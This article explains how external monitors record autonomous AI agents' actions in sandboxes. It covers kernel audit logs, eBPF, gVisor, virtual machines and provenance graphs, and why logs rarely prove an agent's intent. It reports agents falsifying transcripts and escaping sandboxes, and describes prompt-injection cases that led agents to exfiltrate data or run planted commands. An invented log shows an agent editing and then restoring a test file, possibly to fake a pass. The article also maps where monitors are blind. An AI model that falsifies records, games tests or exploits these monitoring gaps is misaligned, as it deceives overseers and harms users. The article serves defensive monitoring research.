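# What external sandbox monitors can observe about autonomous AI agents, and what the records show about goals

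## What an external monitor is and where it records

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop in which the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Companies let such agents write software, test security and handle office work, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. To limit damage, operators usually put the agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep the agent from affecting other systems. An external monitor is a recorder or investigator that operates outside the agent's control and does not depend on the agent's own account. It works from traces: the files an agent opens and changes, the programs it starts, the connections it attempts, and the limits it runs into.

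Those traces drew public attention in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several parties then used the records to try to establish what the agents had done and why. How much a record can show about either depends first on where it was made.

### The agent loop and the sandbox

The program that runs the loop is the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which either writes a final message, ending the turn, or issues a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in that folder". The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and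 sends the longer prompt to the model. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

The harness holds only part of what the model produces. In Codex, the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, reaches the harness only as a summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces the earlier material with a shorter stand-in, part of which is also encrypted. Late in a long run, the model therefore no longer sees everything that came before, which matters when working out what the agent knew.

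*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the limits a sandbox usually imposes: a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, and no credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) unless someone grants them. Programs inside can also get their own list of running processes, which hides the rest of the machine from them. The settings vary by product. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox for Claude Code, a coding agent, allows it to read files but write only inside the project workspace, and denies network access by default.

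A sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools. The Codex sandbox, for example, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides; tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. If an agent can reach an unsandboxed helper tool or an unfiltered channel, the protection is incomplete, and a monitor that records at the sandbox boundary misses anything the agent does by that route.

### Six places to record

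Long before language models, Garfinkel and Rosenblum described the basic trade-off in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*: detection software on the monitored machine has an excellent view of what happens there but is easy to attack, while software on the network is hard to attack but has a poor view. They had human intruders in mind, but an agent with a command line is in much the same position.

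Records made inside the sandbox, whether by a monitoring program or by the agent's own tools, are not external by the definition above. They can capture almost anything that happens there but not what happens elsewhere, and an agent with enough privileges can stop the program or edit the log. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warn that a compromised detector may stop detecting activity or even start to report misleading data.

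The harness produces the transcript: instructions, model output, tool calls and results. The transcript is the most direct record of what the agent read and wrote, but it stops at the tool call. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that one shell command can start further programs that application-level logging never registers. Whether the agent can alter the transcript depends partly on where the harness runs. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the agent loop at first ran inside the same virtual machine as the agent's code, and Anthropic later moved it outside, mainly for reliability. Transcripts from real incidents deserve some suspicion. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face attack, METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated,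 though always on a small scale.

The host's kernel, the core of the operating system, is one level down. Programs must use system calls to the kernel to open a file, start another program or make a connection, so a recorder in the kernel can capture these requests whichever program makes them. The record doesn't show what the requests are for. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same at this level as a compromised agent writing a malicious one. A kernel record is also safe only as long as the agent lacks the privileges to modify the kernel. Zheng and colleagues describe the kernel and network boundaries as tamper-proof, but this is too strong, because Garfinkel and Rosenblum list several ordinary ways a privileged user can modify a running kernel.

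The kernel's coverage also depends on the type of sandbox. Some sandboxes, such as gVisor, answer system calls themselves. gVisor keeps its own table of processes. Those processes do not appear in the host's list, and a system call requesting a process number never reaches the host's kernel. An investigator with only the host's log would miss some of the activity and might not realise it. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes a remedy in which the sandbox streams system-call events to a separate process that the sandboxed programs cannot reach.

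A virtual machine goes further and imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel. The software that runs it, called the hypervisor, can freeze the machine and inspect all of its memory, processor state and storage from outside. Because the hypervisor works with memory pages and registers, the monitor has to reconstruct files and programs from its knowledge of the guest's kernel, and an intruder who rearranges that kernel can mislead the reconstruction. Someone also has to build such a monitor. When Anthropic's business customers asked why their ordinary security software could not look inside Cowork, the answer was that the isolation containing the agent also shut the software out, so the whole virtual machine looked like a single opaque process from the host.

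The agent would have to break out of its virtual machine to alter a record at this level. Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought this unlikely because hypervisors could be small and simple, at about 30,000 lines of code. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) do not rely on that assumption in *Airlock*, because agents have since escaped both containers and virtual machines through misconfigurations and bugs. Their design puts the recorder in its own virtual machine, which the hardware isolates from both the agent's machine and the host. Every file and network request passes through the recorder, which logs the requests but not the agent's computation between them. Throughput on the network-style channel between the two machines is 51–70% lower than when the agent and recorder share one machine.

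At the network boundary, a proxy or firewall can log the destination, time and size of each connection. It does not record activity that stays inside the sandbox, and often does not record the content of what leaves. The agent cannot edit this log without compromising the proxy, but it does choose what to send. Anthropic describes a case, reported by an outside party, in which a planted file led Cowork to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, so a log of destinations would have shown only an approved connection.

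The last place is a third party whose systems the agent touches, such as a website, a mail service or a hosting platform. Its logs cover what arrived and what changed on its own machines, and the agent can alter them only by breaking into those machines too. But the logs give little evidence of what sent a request. Anthropic says that Cowork requests are indistinguishable on its own servers from those sent by any other client of the same interface.

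### Two kinds of independence

A recorder is technically independent when the agent cannot reach it. Zhao (2026) states in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Operators sometimes offer cryptographic signatures as a substitute for independence, but signatures only protect existing entries and don't reveal actions that were never logged. To find out whether an agent's log is complete, an auditor has to compare it with a record that the agent does not write and that no relevant action can bypass, such as the log of a mail gateway that handles all outgoing email.

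Institutional independence means that the investigator does not answer to the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when moving between industry and audit jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor. They grade audits on four levels according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. The first level is the best current practice. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

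A developer can keep logs that no agent could alter and still be the only party to read them. Outside investigators can also end up relying on records that agents have altered. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack comes close to this second case, because its evidence came from OpenAI and some of it contained passages the agents had falsified. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took no payment from OpenAI but accepted API credits and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI set the dates in scope, supplied the transcripts and could redact any non-public information. METR disclosed these terms itself. It also said that some of its judgement calls in drafting were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's investigation of itself,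 for which it engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

Both accounts still have value, but the word "independent" needs explaining each time it is used. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) has a sensible rule for the related word "verified": whoever uses it should name the validator, the source of the evidence, how the validator is separate from the actor, and where checking stopped.

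### Four claims, from event to purpose

Suppose a folder of backups disappears while an agent is working. An investigator might make any of four claims about it, each stronger than the last.

1. An event occurred: something deleted the folder at 14:02.
2. This agent caused it.
3. The agent knew what it was doing, for example that these were the only backups.
4. The agent did it for a given purpose, say to free disk space, or to stop anyone from restoring an earlier version.

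One trustworthy system record can settle the first claim, that the folder was deleted. Showing that nothing deleted it is harder because the log must be complete, and Zhao follows financial auditing in testing occurrence and completeness separately. To settle the second claim, that this agent deleted the folder, the investigator needs a chain of evidence that links the deletion to the agent and rules out a scheduled clean-up job or another agent on the same machine. In Zhao's teaching example of an office agent that sends email, the gateway logs every delivery, and one recommended repair is to make it also log which client sent each message.

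The third and fourth claims concern the agent itself, and even excellent records are not enough to establish them. Abdollahi and colleagues state that their guarantee does not establish the intent behind actions the policy permits.

Other fields grade claims in a similar way. The University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions* describes how forensic scientists rank claims, from where a trace came from, to what someone did, to whether it was an offence. The university's *Activity level propositions* gives the example of a kick. Proving the kick does not prove assault, because the kick may have been lawful. Criminal law supplies the distinction between the top two claims. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person causes a result *knowingly* if aware that it is practically certain to follow, and *purposely* if causing it is the person's "conscious object".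 Proof of purpose also satisfies a requirement of knowledge, but not the other way round.

Monitoring doesn't require settling whether anything about a language model is conscious. The third claim can be read more modestly, to mean that the relevant information was in the agent's input and that the agent's choices depended on it. A transcript can show that the information was in the input, but it usually takes an experiment to show that the choices depended on it.

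In the fourth claim, an agent's intent is the outcome it took a particular action to bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for this. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring the outcome about. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the money had been coming anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. For the backups, the question is whether the agent would still have deleted them with plenty of disk space free.

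*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) notes that the law can treat a side effect as intended when it was extremely likely. On that broader reading, Bob intended to destroy the car, and the third and fourth claims become nearly the same. The distinction still matters for agents, because an agent that deletes backups to make room and one that deletes them to prevent a rollback need different fixes. Both readings require the agent to have foreseen the result, so a freak accident does not count as intended.

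A goal is broader than an intent. It is an outcome that an agent's choices tend to bring about across varied circumstances, so a single run is weak evidence of one. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two human negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. The result alone does not distinguish them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents, and that repeated failure may show only a lack of ability. In one of their experiments, an agent had to cross a small maze to a target square. The maze also contained a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that strayed from the best route went towards it.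 A log of those moves would fit an agent that was after the key about as well as one that was after the target and got distracted.

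## Recording file operations and program execution

Claims about what an agent did to a computer are based largely on records of the programs it started and the files it changed. Agent sandboxes usually run Linux, where most of these records come from system calls.

### From tool call to kernel

A coding agent may have only three tools. *SWE-OPD* (2026), a paper on training such agents, gives its agent an editor that views and changes files, a tool that runs shell commands, and a tool that ends the task. A shell is a program that reads typed commands and starts the programs they name. Shell commands often make up most of an agent's tool calls. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), they made up 53.2% to 79.5% of tool calls on Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, depending on the model.

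Suppose a tool call contains the command `cat notes.txt`, which prints a file. The harness passes the command to a shell, and a series of system calls follows.

1. The shell calls `clone`, or the older `fork`. The kernel creates a new process, meaning a running program with its own number, as a copy of the shell.
2. The new process calls `execve` with the path of a program and its arguments. The kernel replaces the copied shell with `cat`, but the process keeps its number.
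3. `cat` calls `openat` with the name of the file and flags for reading, writing or creating. The kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file.
4. `cat` calls `read` to fetch the text and `write` to print it. Both calls use descriptors, not file names.
5. `cat` calls `close` and then `exit_group` with an exit code, by convention 0 for success and anything else for failure.

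pkg.go.dev's *seccheck* (2025), the reference page for gVisor's recording package, prints a real log of a shell starting a program this way. Process 1, named `bash`, calls `fork` and gets back 110, the number of the new process. Process 110 then calls `execve` with the path `/bin/sleep` and the arguments `sleep` and `5`. Its name in that record is still `bash`, because the new program has not loaded yet, and only in the next record does it become `sleep`. Anyone who went by names alone would put the call down to the original shell. Process numbers are a better guide, although the kernel reuses them after a process ends. gVisor can attach each process's start time to its records, which separates two processes that had the same number.

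An edit made with the editor tool can produce fewer log entries. If a long-running helper program makes the edit, the log contains the helper's `openat` and `write` calls but no new process.

### The fields of a record

Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* explains one event from Linux Audit, the kernel's built-in logging system. A user tried to print a protected settings file with `cat /etc/ssh/sshd_config`. Audit recorded the attempt as four entries with the same timestamp and serial number.

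The main entry describes the system call. It gives the time to the millisecond, the call's number (2, which means `open`), the process number (3538), the parent's number (2686), the user, and the program's short name and full path. It also shows that the call failed (`success=no`) with a return value of −13, the Linux code for "permission denied". The call's first four arguments appear as raw hexadecimal numbers. One of them is only the memory address of the file name, so the kernel adds a second entry with the path itself, the file's owner and permissions, and its inode (the number that identifies it in the file system, whatever its name). One of the other two entries gives the folder the process was working in, which is needed to interpret a relative path, and the other gives the full command line.

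Linux Audit records the ID of the user who originally logged in and the ID of the user whose rights the process now has. The login ID stays the same even if the process switches accounts. This helps investigators trace human intruders but is less useful for agents, because an agent started from a developer's terminal normally has the developer's ID in both fields. To distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's, an investigator has to follow the parent process IDs back to the agent's harness.

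According to Red Hat's *RHEL Audit System Reference*, when a shell runs a script, the field for the program's path contains the shell, `/bin/bash`, and the script's name appears only in other fields. A search by program path would therefore return many records with the same path, whichever scripts had run.

The flags on an `openat` call distinguish opening a file to read it from opening it to change it. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Linux workloads Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists yes-or-no fields for whether a program opened a file for reading, opened it for writing or created it. An investigator needs further evidence to prove that the file changed, such as a `write` call that returned a number of bytes or a flag that empties the file on opening, because a program can open a file for writing without changing it.

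### Audit logs and eBPF

In Linux Audit, as *Ellipsis* (2022) describes it, the kernel compares each system call with rules that an administrator has set. When a call matches, the kernel adds an entry to a memory buffer and lets the program continue. Background programs later write the buffer to disk. Audit comes with Linux, but its logs are large. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich ran a simulated mail server under Linux Audit for three minutes and got 26 GB of log. Much of this is formatting. An average Audit record takes up 850 bytes, while their own recorder fits the same information about a system call into 17 bytes.

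That recorder uses eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small programs into a running kernel. The kernel first checks that the program will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. It then runs the program each time a chosen event occurs, such as the start of an `execve` call. The eBPF program copies the event's details into a buffer, and an ordinary program outside the kernel saves them. Loading eBPF programs normally requires administrator rights. In the current version of Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight, only the recording part has those rights and the agent runs as a normal user, so the agent cannot simply unload the recorder.

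A record made at the start of a system call shows an attempt, which the kernel may then refuse. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* that a record of what happened also needs the outcome. To capture it, most kinds of eBPF program need a second attachment at the end of the call, which roughly doubles the work per event. Houssel and colleagues prefer to attach to the security checks the kernel makes before allowing an operation, because a program that runs last among those checks gets both the arguments and the verdict.

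Sekar and colleagues stayed with system calls because using the security checks requires rebuilding the kernel on some distributions, including Ubuntu. The checks also may not cover every way data can move. Houssel and colleagues cite earlier work that found gaps in Linux 4.3, and kernel developers have closed only some of them.

Which events a monitor records matters as much as how it records them. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reduces an agent's activity to six operations: creating a process, loading a program, exiting, reading, writing and renaming. Its recorder discards failed operations, which keeps false links out of the reconstruction but also removes every attempt that the sandbox blocked. Deletion is not among the six, so Agent-Warden alone could not show that anyone deleted the folder of backups in the earlier example. Sekar and colleagues' list of 80 system calls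 includes deletion but omits `stat`, which programs use to check whether a file exists and how large it is, so an agent could look for a file without leaving a record.

### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor, which answers system calls itself, can produce a record at 973 points, according to its documentation. The basic record of a system call contains its number and six arguments, and for many calls gVisor adds named fields such as the path. Some of the most useful details are optional because they are large or slow to collect: the full path behind a file descriptor, the data that passes through `read` and `write`, and a hash of the program file, a short code that identifies its exact contents. The operator has to choose these in advance. Recording that starts together with the sandbox covers the whole run, while recording switched on after an alarm lacks whatever came before.

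*Sandlock* (2026) notes that gVisor slows programs down and can cause problems for build tools that depend on fine details of system calls, and coding agents run such tools constantly.

To see individual system calls in an ordinary virtual machine, an investigator must either run a recorder in the guest's kernel, where a sufficiently privileged agent can reach it, or reconstruct the calls from the machine's memory, as Garfinkel and Rosenblum described. *Tracekit Box* (2026) focuses instead on what leaves the machine. It gives each job its own small virtual machine and returns the agent's changes to the host file by file, with a recorded decision on each. The resulting list is dependable, but it can't replace a history of what happened inside the machine.

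### Comparing the disk before and after

A monitor can also compare files at two points in time instead of recording events. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-effective Attack Forensics by Recording and Correlating File System Changes*, built a system called Artisan that takes a snapshot every minute and stores only the differences. They designed it for devices with little storage, such as smart-home hubs. Artisan infers events from the files. If the contents of one file appear in another, it infers a copy, and if a program's code contains a file's name, it infers that the program may have read or written that file.

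In tests on 16 attacks from the literature, 93.9% of the items Artisan linked to an attack belonged there, and it found 98.8% of the items it should have found. But smart-home hubs repeat a few actions. An agent that installs packages and rewrites half a project in an afternoon would make far more changes for the method to account for, and Yu and colleagues did not test the method on agents.

A more basic weakness, which Houssel and colleagues point out, is that an attacker can change the disk between two snapshots and leave no difference between them. An agent can do the same unintentionally, by creating a temporary file and deleting it before the next snapshot.

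In *SWE-MILE* (2026), a harness for coding agents ties snapshots to the agent's actions by comparing hashes of the project before and after each tool call. This catches edits made through the shell as well as those made with the editing tool, but misses a change that a single command makes and then reverses. A design goal of Sandlock is a sandbox that holds an agent's file changes separately until someone has previewed them and decided whether to keep them. Such a preview would show the final changes but not the steps that led to them.

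Unlike most system-call logs, snapshots can preserve what a file contained. The two methods work best together, with the log supplying the order of events and the snapshots the contents.

### What recording costs

Several groups have measured the overhead of recording, three of them with agents or agent-like workloads in mind. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their eBPF recorder and Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight on the same three Claude Code tasks: understanding a repository, writing code and compiling it.

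| Recorder | Workload | Added cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Audit | Simulated mail server; launching a tiny program repeatedly | Runs take about 8 and 5 times as long | Sekar and colleagues |
| eAudit (eBPF) | The same two workloads | 4–5% in processor time | Sekar and colleagues |
| eAudit (eBPF) | File and network workloads | 12% and 5.9% in processor time | Houssel and colleagues |
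| AgentSight (eBPF) | Three Claude Code tasks | 0.4–4.9% in running time | Zheng and colleagues |
| AgentSight (eBPF) | Three similar tasks | 1.7–4.5% in running time | Bao and colleagues |
| AgentLoupe (eBPF) | The same three tasks | 4.5–8.0% in running time | Bao and colleagues |
| Agent-Warden (eBPF) | Synthetic cycle of agent-like operations | 0.2–3.5% in running time | Cui and colleagues |
| Artisan (snapshots) | Simulated mail server | 3.68% in running time | Yu and colleagues |

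These figures are only roughly comparable, because the machines, the measures and especially the workloads differ. The mail-server benchmark makes file-related system calls almost constantly, while an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. Bao and colleagues note that on longer tasks, ordinary variation in the network and in the number of model calls outweighs the overhead of recording. When they switched off part of their recorder, the compilation task finished 0.1% faster than with no recorder, so differences of a percentage point or two probably mean very little.

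Limiting what the recorder monitors reduces overhead further. Houssel and colleagues compared ways of recording activity in one container, a common form of sandbox that shares the host's kernel. In a test that launched many programs, recording everything and sorting it afterwards added 1.66% overhead, while attaching the recorder only to that container added 0.45%.

Running time is therefore a poor reason to leave an agent unrecorded, but storage can be a better one. The smallest log that Sekar and colleagues collected from existing recorders took up 9 GB for three minutes. Even a tenth of that rate would produce more than 400 GB a day. Compact formats and snapshots both reduce storage a great deal. Artisan needed 82 MB a day, compared with 1.28 GB for audit logging. Some recorders also lose events under heavy load.

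### What system records omit

Once a program has data in memory, it can search, sort or encrypt it without making a system call. The log might show a program reading a customer list and later writing a file of a similar size, but not what the program did in between. Programs can also ask the kernel to map a file into memory and then read it without calling `read`. Cui and colleagues list this among the activities their recorder cannot capture, along with the use of `io_uring`, a Linux interface through which programs submit file operations in batches.

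Interpreters such as Python widen this gap because they read code and run it within their own process. If an agent keeps a Python session open and sends it code piece by piece, the kernel's log may contain a single `execve` at the beginning, followed by the files and connections the code uses. Fifty tool calls could run in one process, and the log would contain neither the code nor the names of the functions it ran. The harness's transcript would normally contain the code the agent sent, but not necessarily what that code fetched and ran.

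File contents are usually missing from the logs too. Sekar and colleagues record every argument of the 80 system calls they log, except the data being read or written. An investigator can see that a program wrote 2,000 bytes to a settings file, but not which setting it changed. Recording all of this data would quickly fill disks and put passwords and private documents into the log. Zheng and colleagues already tell users to treat AgentSight's records as sensitive because they can include prompts, file paths and model responses.

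When an agent acts on another machine, the log records only the local side of the exchange. A `connect` call includes an address, and the calls that follow may include byte counts. If the agent tells a remote server to delete a database, the local record may look much like that of a harmless query. A recorder can also miss delayed effects on the same machine. AgentSight follows the agent's process tree, but a job that the agent schedules for later starts under the system's scheduler, outside that tree, as Bao and colleagues point out.

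The records also lack the reason for an action. They can still settle what happened, so Zheng and colleagues are too harsh in calling system events "meaningless noise" without the instructions that led to them. Joining the records to prompts takes extra work, and even a complete join would add only the agent's instructions and stated reasons, which may not be its real reasons.

### An example: the rewritten test file

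In the following invented log, an agent has been told to make a failing test suite pass. The project contains a source file, `price.py`, and a test file, `test_price.py`, which the program `pytest` runs. Process 400, a helper inside the sandbox, carries out the agent's tool calls and starts a new shell for each command. The table omits the shells' own records and the many library files that Python opens. The monitor also hashes both project files after each tool call.

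| Time | Process (parent) | Record | Result | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | 512 (511) | `execve`: `python -m pytest` | Started | First test run |
| 10:02:12 | 512 (511) | `openat`: `test_price.py`, for reading | Opened | Python loads the tests |
| 10:02:15 | 512 (511) | `exit_group` | Exit code 1 | `pytest`'s code for failed tests |
| 10:02:41 | 519 (518) | `execve`: `cat price.py` | Started | Command to print the source |
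| 10:02:41 | 519 (518) | `openat`: `price.py`, for reading | Opened | No writing flag |
| 10:03:58 | 400 (1) | `openat`: `test_price.py`, for writing, emptied on opening | Opened | The helper makes the edit, so no new process starts |
| 10:03:58 | 400 (1) | `write`: `test_price.py` | 2,268 bytes | New contents, not captured |
| 10:03:59 | Monitor | Hash of `test_price.py` | `a91c` becomes `5e07` | The contents have changed |
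| 10:04:20 | 533 (532) | `execve`: `python -m pytest` | Started | Second test run |
| 10:04:23 | 533 (532) | `exit_group` | Exit code 0 | `pytest` reports no failures |
| 10:05:02 | 540 (539) | `execve`: `git restore test_price.py` | Started | Git stores earlier versions of files |
| 10:05:02 | 540 (539) | `write`: `test_price.py` | 2,310 bytes | 42 bytes longer than the edited version |
| 10:05:03 | Monitor | Hash of `test_price.py` | `5e07` becomes `a91c` | The original contents are back |

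The hash of `price.py` was the same after every tool call.

If the recorder was working and nobody tampered with it, the records prove that `pytest` ran twice, exiting with code 1 and then code 0, and that the helper replaced the contents of the test file between the two runs. They also prove that Git then restored the original contents. The matching hash is stronger evidence of this than the command line, because `git restore` would also have succeeded if the stored version had differed from the one the agent started with. The source file had the same contents after every step, so both files ended as they began.

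Comparing only those two files before and after the whole job would have shown no difference. The hashes taken after each tool call reveal the edit only because the agent edited and restored the file in separate calls. If it had done everything in one shell command, the hashes would have matched, and only the system-call records would have shown that the file changed. A search of the whole project folder might still have found leftovers, such as files that `pytest` caches between runs.

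Other conclusions that seem obvious from the log are uncertain. The edit probably caused the exit code's change from 1 to 0, but some tests pass or fail depending on the time of day or the state of a network, and nobody ran the original tests a second time. Exit code 0 does not prove that the tests passed, because `pytest` also returns it when an instruction in a file makes it skip them. A saved copy of the edited file would show whether the edit corrected a wrong expected price or switched off the failing test.

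Although `cat` opened the source file, the agent may have received only part of the code, because harnesses sometimes truncate long output before passing it to the model. The transcript would show how much the agent received. It should also show whether the agent had the result of the second run before it restored the file. The order of events suggests that it did but does not prove it.

The purpose of the edit is harder to establish, because the log could be identical under two different explanations. The agent may have changed the test to find out whether the fault was in the test or the source, then restored it as a careful programmer would. Or it may have weakened the test to try to get a pass, then restored the file to hide the change.

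## Linking system events to prompts and tool calls

To find out which instruction led the agent to rewrite the test file, an investigator has to join the system log to the transcript of the same run. The transcript would contain the prompts, tool calls and model replies that the log lacks, but not process IDs or evidence of what the kernel allowed.

### Two records of one run

An agent's transcript and the system record can each contain entries missing from the other. A transcript can include a command that never ran, because the sandbox blocked it, the program was missing or the agent falsified the entry. A system record can include hundreds of events that no tool call mentions, because one command started a program that started others. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) adds that a process's connection to a server does not by itself identify which agent requested it.

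Matching timestamps is the obvious way to link system events to prompts and tool calls, and it works well enough when one agent runs one command at a time. When several agents are working, an event may occur just after one agent's tool call but result from another's. Wong and Chen consider a wrong link worse than a missing one because it can lead people to blame one agent for something another did.

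### AgentSight: joining the records afterwards

Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight collects both records itself, from outside the agent's code. An agent's messages to the model are normally encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. A program using TLS passes plain text to a library function, `SSL_write`, which encrypts and sends it, and receives decrypted replies from `SSL_read`. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to these two functions and copies the text before encryption or after decryption, so it doesn't need a decryption key or a change to the agent. Replies arrive in fragments while the model is still writing, and an ordinary program reassembles them.

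This text, which Zheng and colleagues call the "intent stream", contains what the harness sent and what the model wrote back. The name is too strong, because the text is at best evidence about intent. Anything the model's provider has encrypted separately, such as the reasoning block in Codex, remains unreadable.

Other eBPF programs record the kernel's side: programs started, files opened, connections attempted. A filter in the kernel follows every new process that descends from the agent and discards events from the rest of the machine. AgentSight then looks for three signs that an event belongs to a particular reply:

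- **Process tree.** The process descends from the agent.
- **Time.** The event follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

In the test-file example, all three signs would probably connect process 512 to the tool call that requested `python -m pytest`, if the monitor counted the helper as part of the agent. The edit to `test_price.py` started no new process, so the process tree would lead only to the helper, which carries out every tool call. The monitor would have to use the time and the file name to link the edit to its tool call.

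In a second stage, AgentSight gives the joined trace to another language model and instructs it to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues report three case studies. In one, they told a coding agent to download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them, read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, in a command disguised as a build step. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which ran from the page download to the upload. The analyst model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions did not fit the assigned task. In another, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the analyst model identified the loop. In the last, six coding agents worked on one project, producing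 3,153 events after merging. The trace showed agents waiting for one another's work and retrying when another agent had locked a file.

These are demonstrations on chosen cases. Zheng and colleagues did not count how many links were wrong, or how often the analyst model flagged a harmless run, so they have little evidence for their statement that the three signs together "definitively establish" causal relationships. The measured slowdown of at most 4.9% is better supported, though it comes from only three runs per task with the recorder and three without. The "less than 3%" in the paper's abstract is the average over the tasks.

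In their paper, Zheng and colleagues raise only two difficulties, the delay and cost of the analyst model. They list more practical ones in the tool's documentation. Live capture works only on Linux. Claude Code and programs built on Node.js carry their own copy of the TLS library, so the recorder has to find the right functions inside each program. With Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, even a successful capture yields no model messages, because the traffic is in a different format. AgentSight then falls back on Cursor's own session files, which are not an external record.

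### Provenance graphs and false dependencies

Process trees can't link an event to an agent when the only connection between them is a file, such as a script that the agent writes and the system's scheduler runs later.

Security researchers faced this problem with human intruders. BackTracker, described in King and Chen's *Backtracking Intrusions*, starts from a suspicious file and works back through every file and process that could have affected it. The result is a provenance graph, in which arrows between processes, files and network connections show which could have influenced which. An arrow runs from a process to any file it writes to, and from a file to any process that reads it. *SoK*, by Inam, Chen and colleagues, describes how analysts trace such graphs backward to find the cause of an attack and forward to find the damage.

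*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) gives the usual rule for deciding when one event depends on another. An event (u, v, t) means that something passed from u to v at time t. A second event depends on a first if v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂, that is, if the first event's destination is the second's source and the first happened earlier.

The rule captures only possible influence. Suppose a program reads a customer list at 9:00 and a recipe at 9:05, then writes a file at 9:10. Under the rule, the file depends on both, even if it contains only the recipe. System records don't show what happens inside a process, so each output must be treated as depending on every earlier input. Researchers call this dependency explosion, and it is worst in long-running programs. *HADES* (2024) describes the same effect between machines when the arrows are based only on network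 connections. An agent's harness is a bad case because it may run for hours with every file and web page passing through it.

The records used to build the graph also introduce errors. In *Minding the Gap*, Kimm, Mishra and Sekar examined Linux audit data from a research programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Even in the most complete dataset they had seen from that programme, they could not identify 158,850 files and 11,600 processes. A common reason is that recording starts after a program has opened a file, so later entries contain the file's descriptor but not its name. More than three quarters of the files had no recorded operations, and about 90% of those were pipes, which shell commands routinely use to pass one program's output to the next.

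The data also implied connections that never existed. When one user logs out and another logs in, the second may get the same terminal number, and the graph then shows information flowing from the first user's programs to the second's. Kimm and colleagues found that about 4 billion of the trillions of possible paths ran through terminals and similar devices. Events can also appear in the wrong order because the clocks of different processor cores disagree slightly, so a child process may seem to act before its parent has created it. To fix these problems, they identify each file or pipe by the kernel's own data instead of its name, and query the operating system for missing details while the machine is still running. This added 2.4% to the overhead of their earlier recorder.

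One established remedy for dependency explosion is to divide a long-running program into units of work, so that an output depends only on inputs from the same unit. Inam and colleagues describe BEEP, a system that finds a program's main loop by observing trial runs and then marks the start of each pass through it. For an agent, the natural unit is a prompt and whatever follows from it.

### AgentLoupe: labels that travel with files

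Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe, published in October 2026, around that unit. It reads model traffic at the same TLS functions as AgentSight does. It recognises a new prompt by keywords near the start of the message, and the kernel then assigns the sending thread the next number in a rising sequence. The label consists only of this number, called the `chain_id`. A log outside the kernel stores the text of the prompt and the reply under the same number.

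The label then spreads to anything a labeled item touches. In the main case study, an agent wrote a script that gave a remote party control of a shell, and added a schedule entry to run the script every hour.

1. The agent's process starts another process, which inherits the label.
2. That process writes the script, and AgentLoupe stores the label against the script's inode.
3. Later the scheduler, which has no family connection to the agent, opens and runs the files. The processes involved pick up the label.
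4. The script makes a network connection, and the label attaches to that too. A process that receives data through a labelled connection takes on the label in turn.

AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries and connected the network activity to the conversation in which the agent had written the script. In a second test, an agent added a malicious instruction to `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read when they start. In a later session, an agent received an ordinary request and ran the planted command, and the label on the file linked this session to the earlier one.

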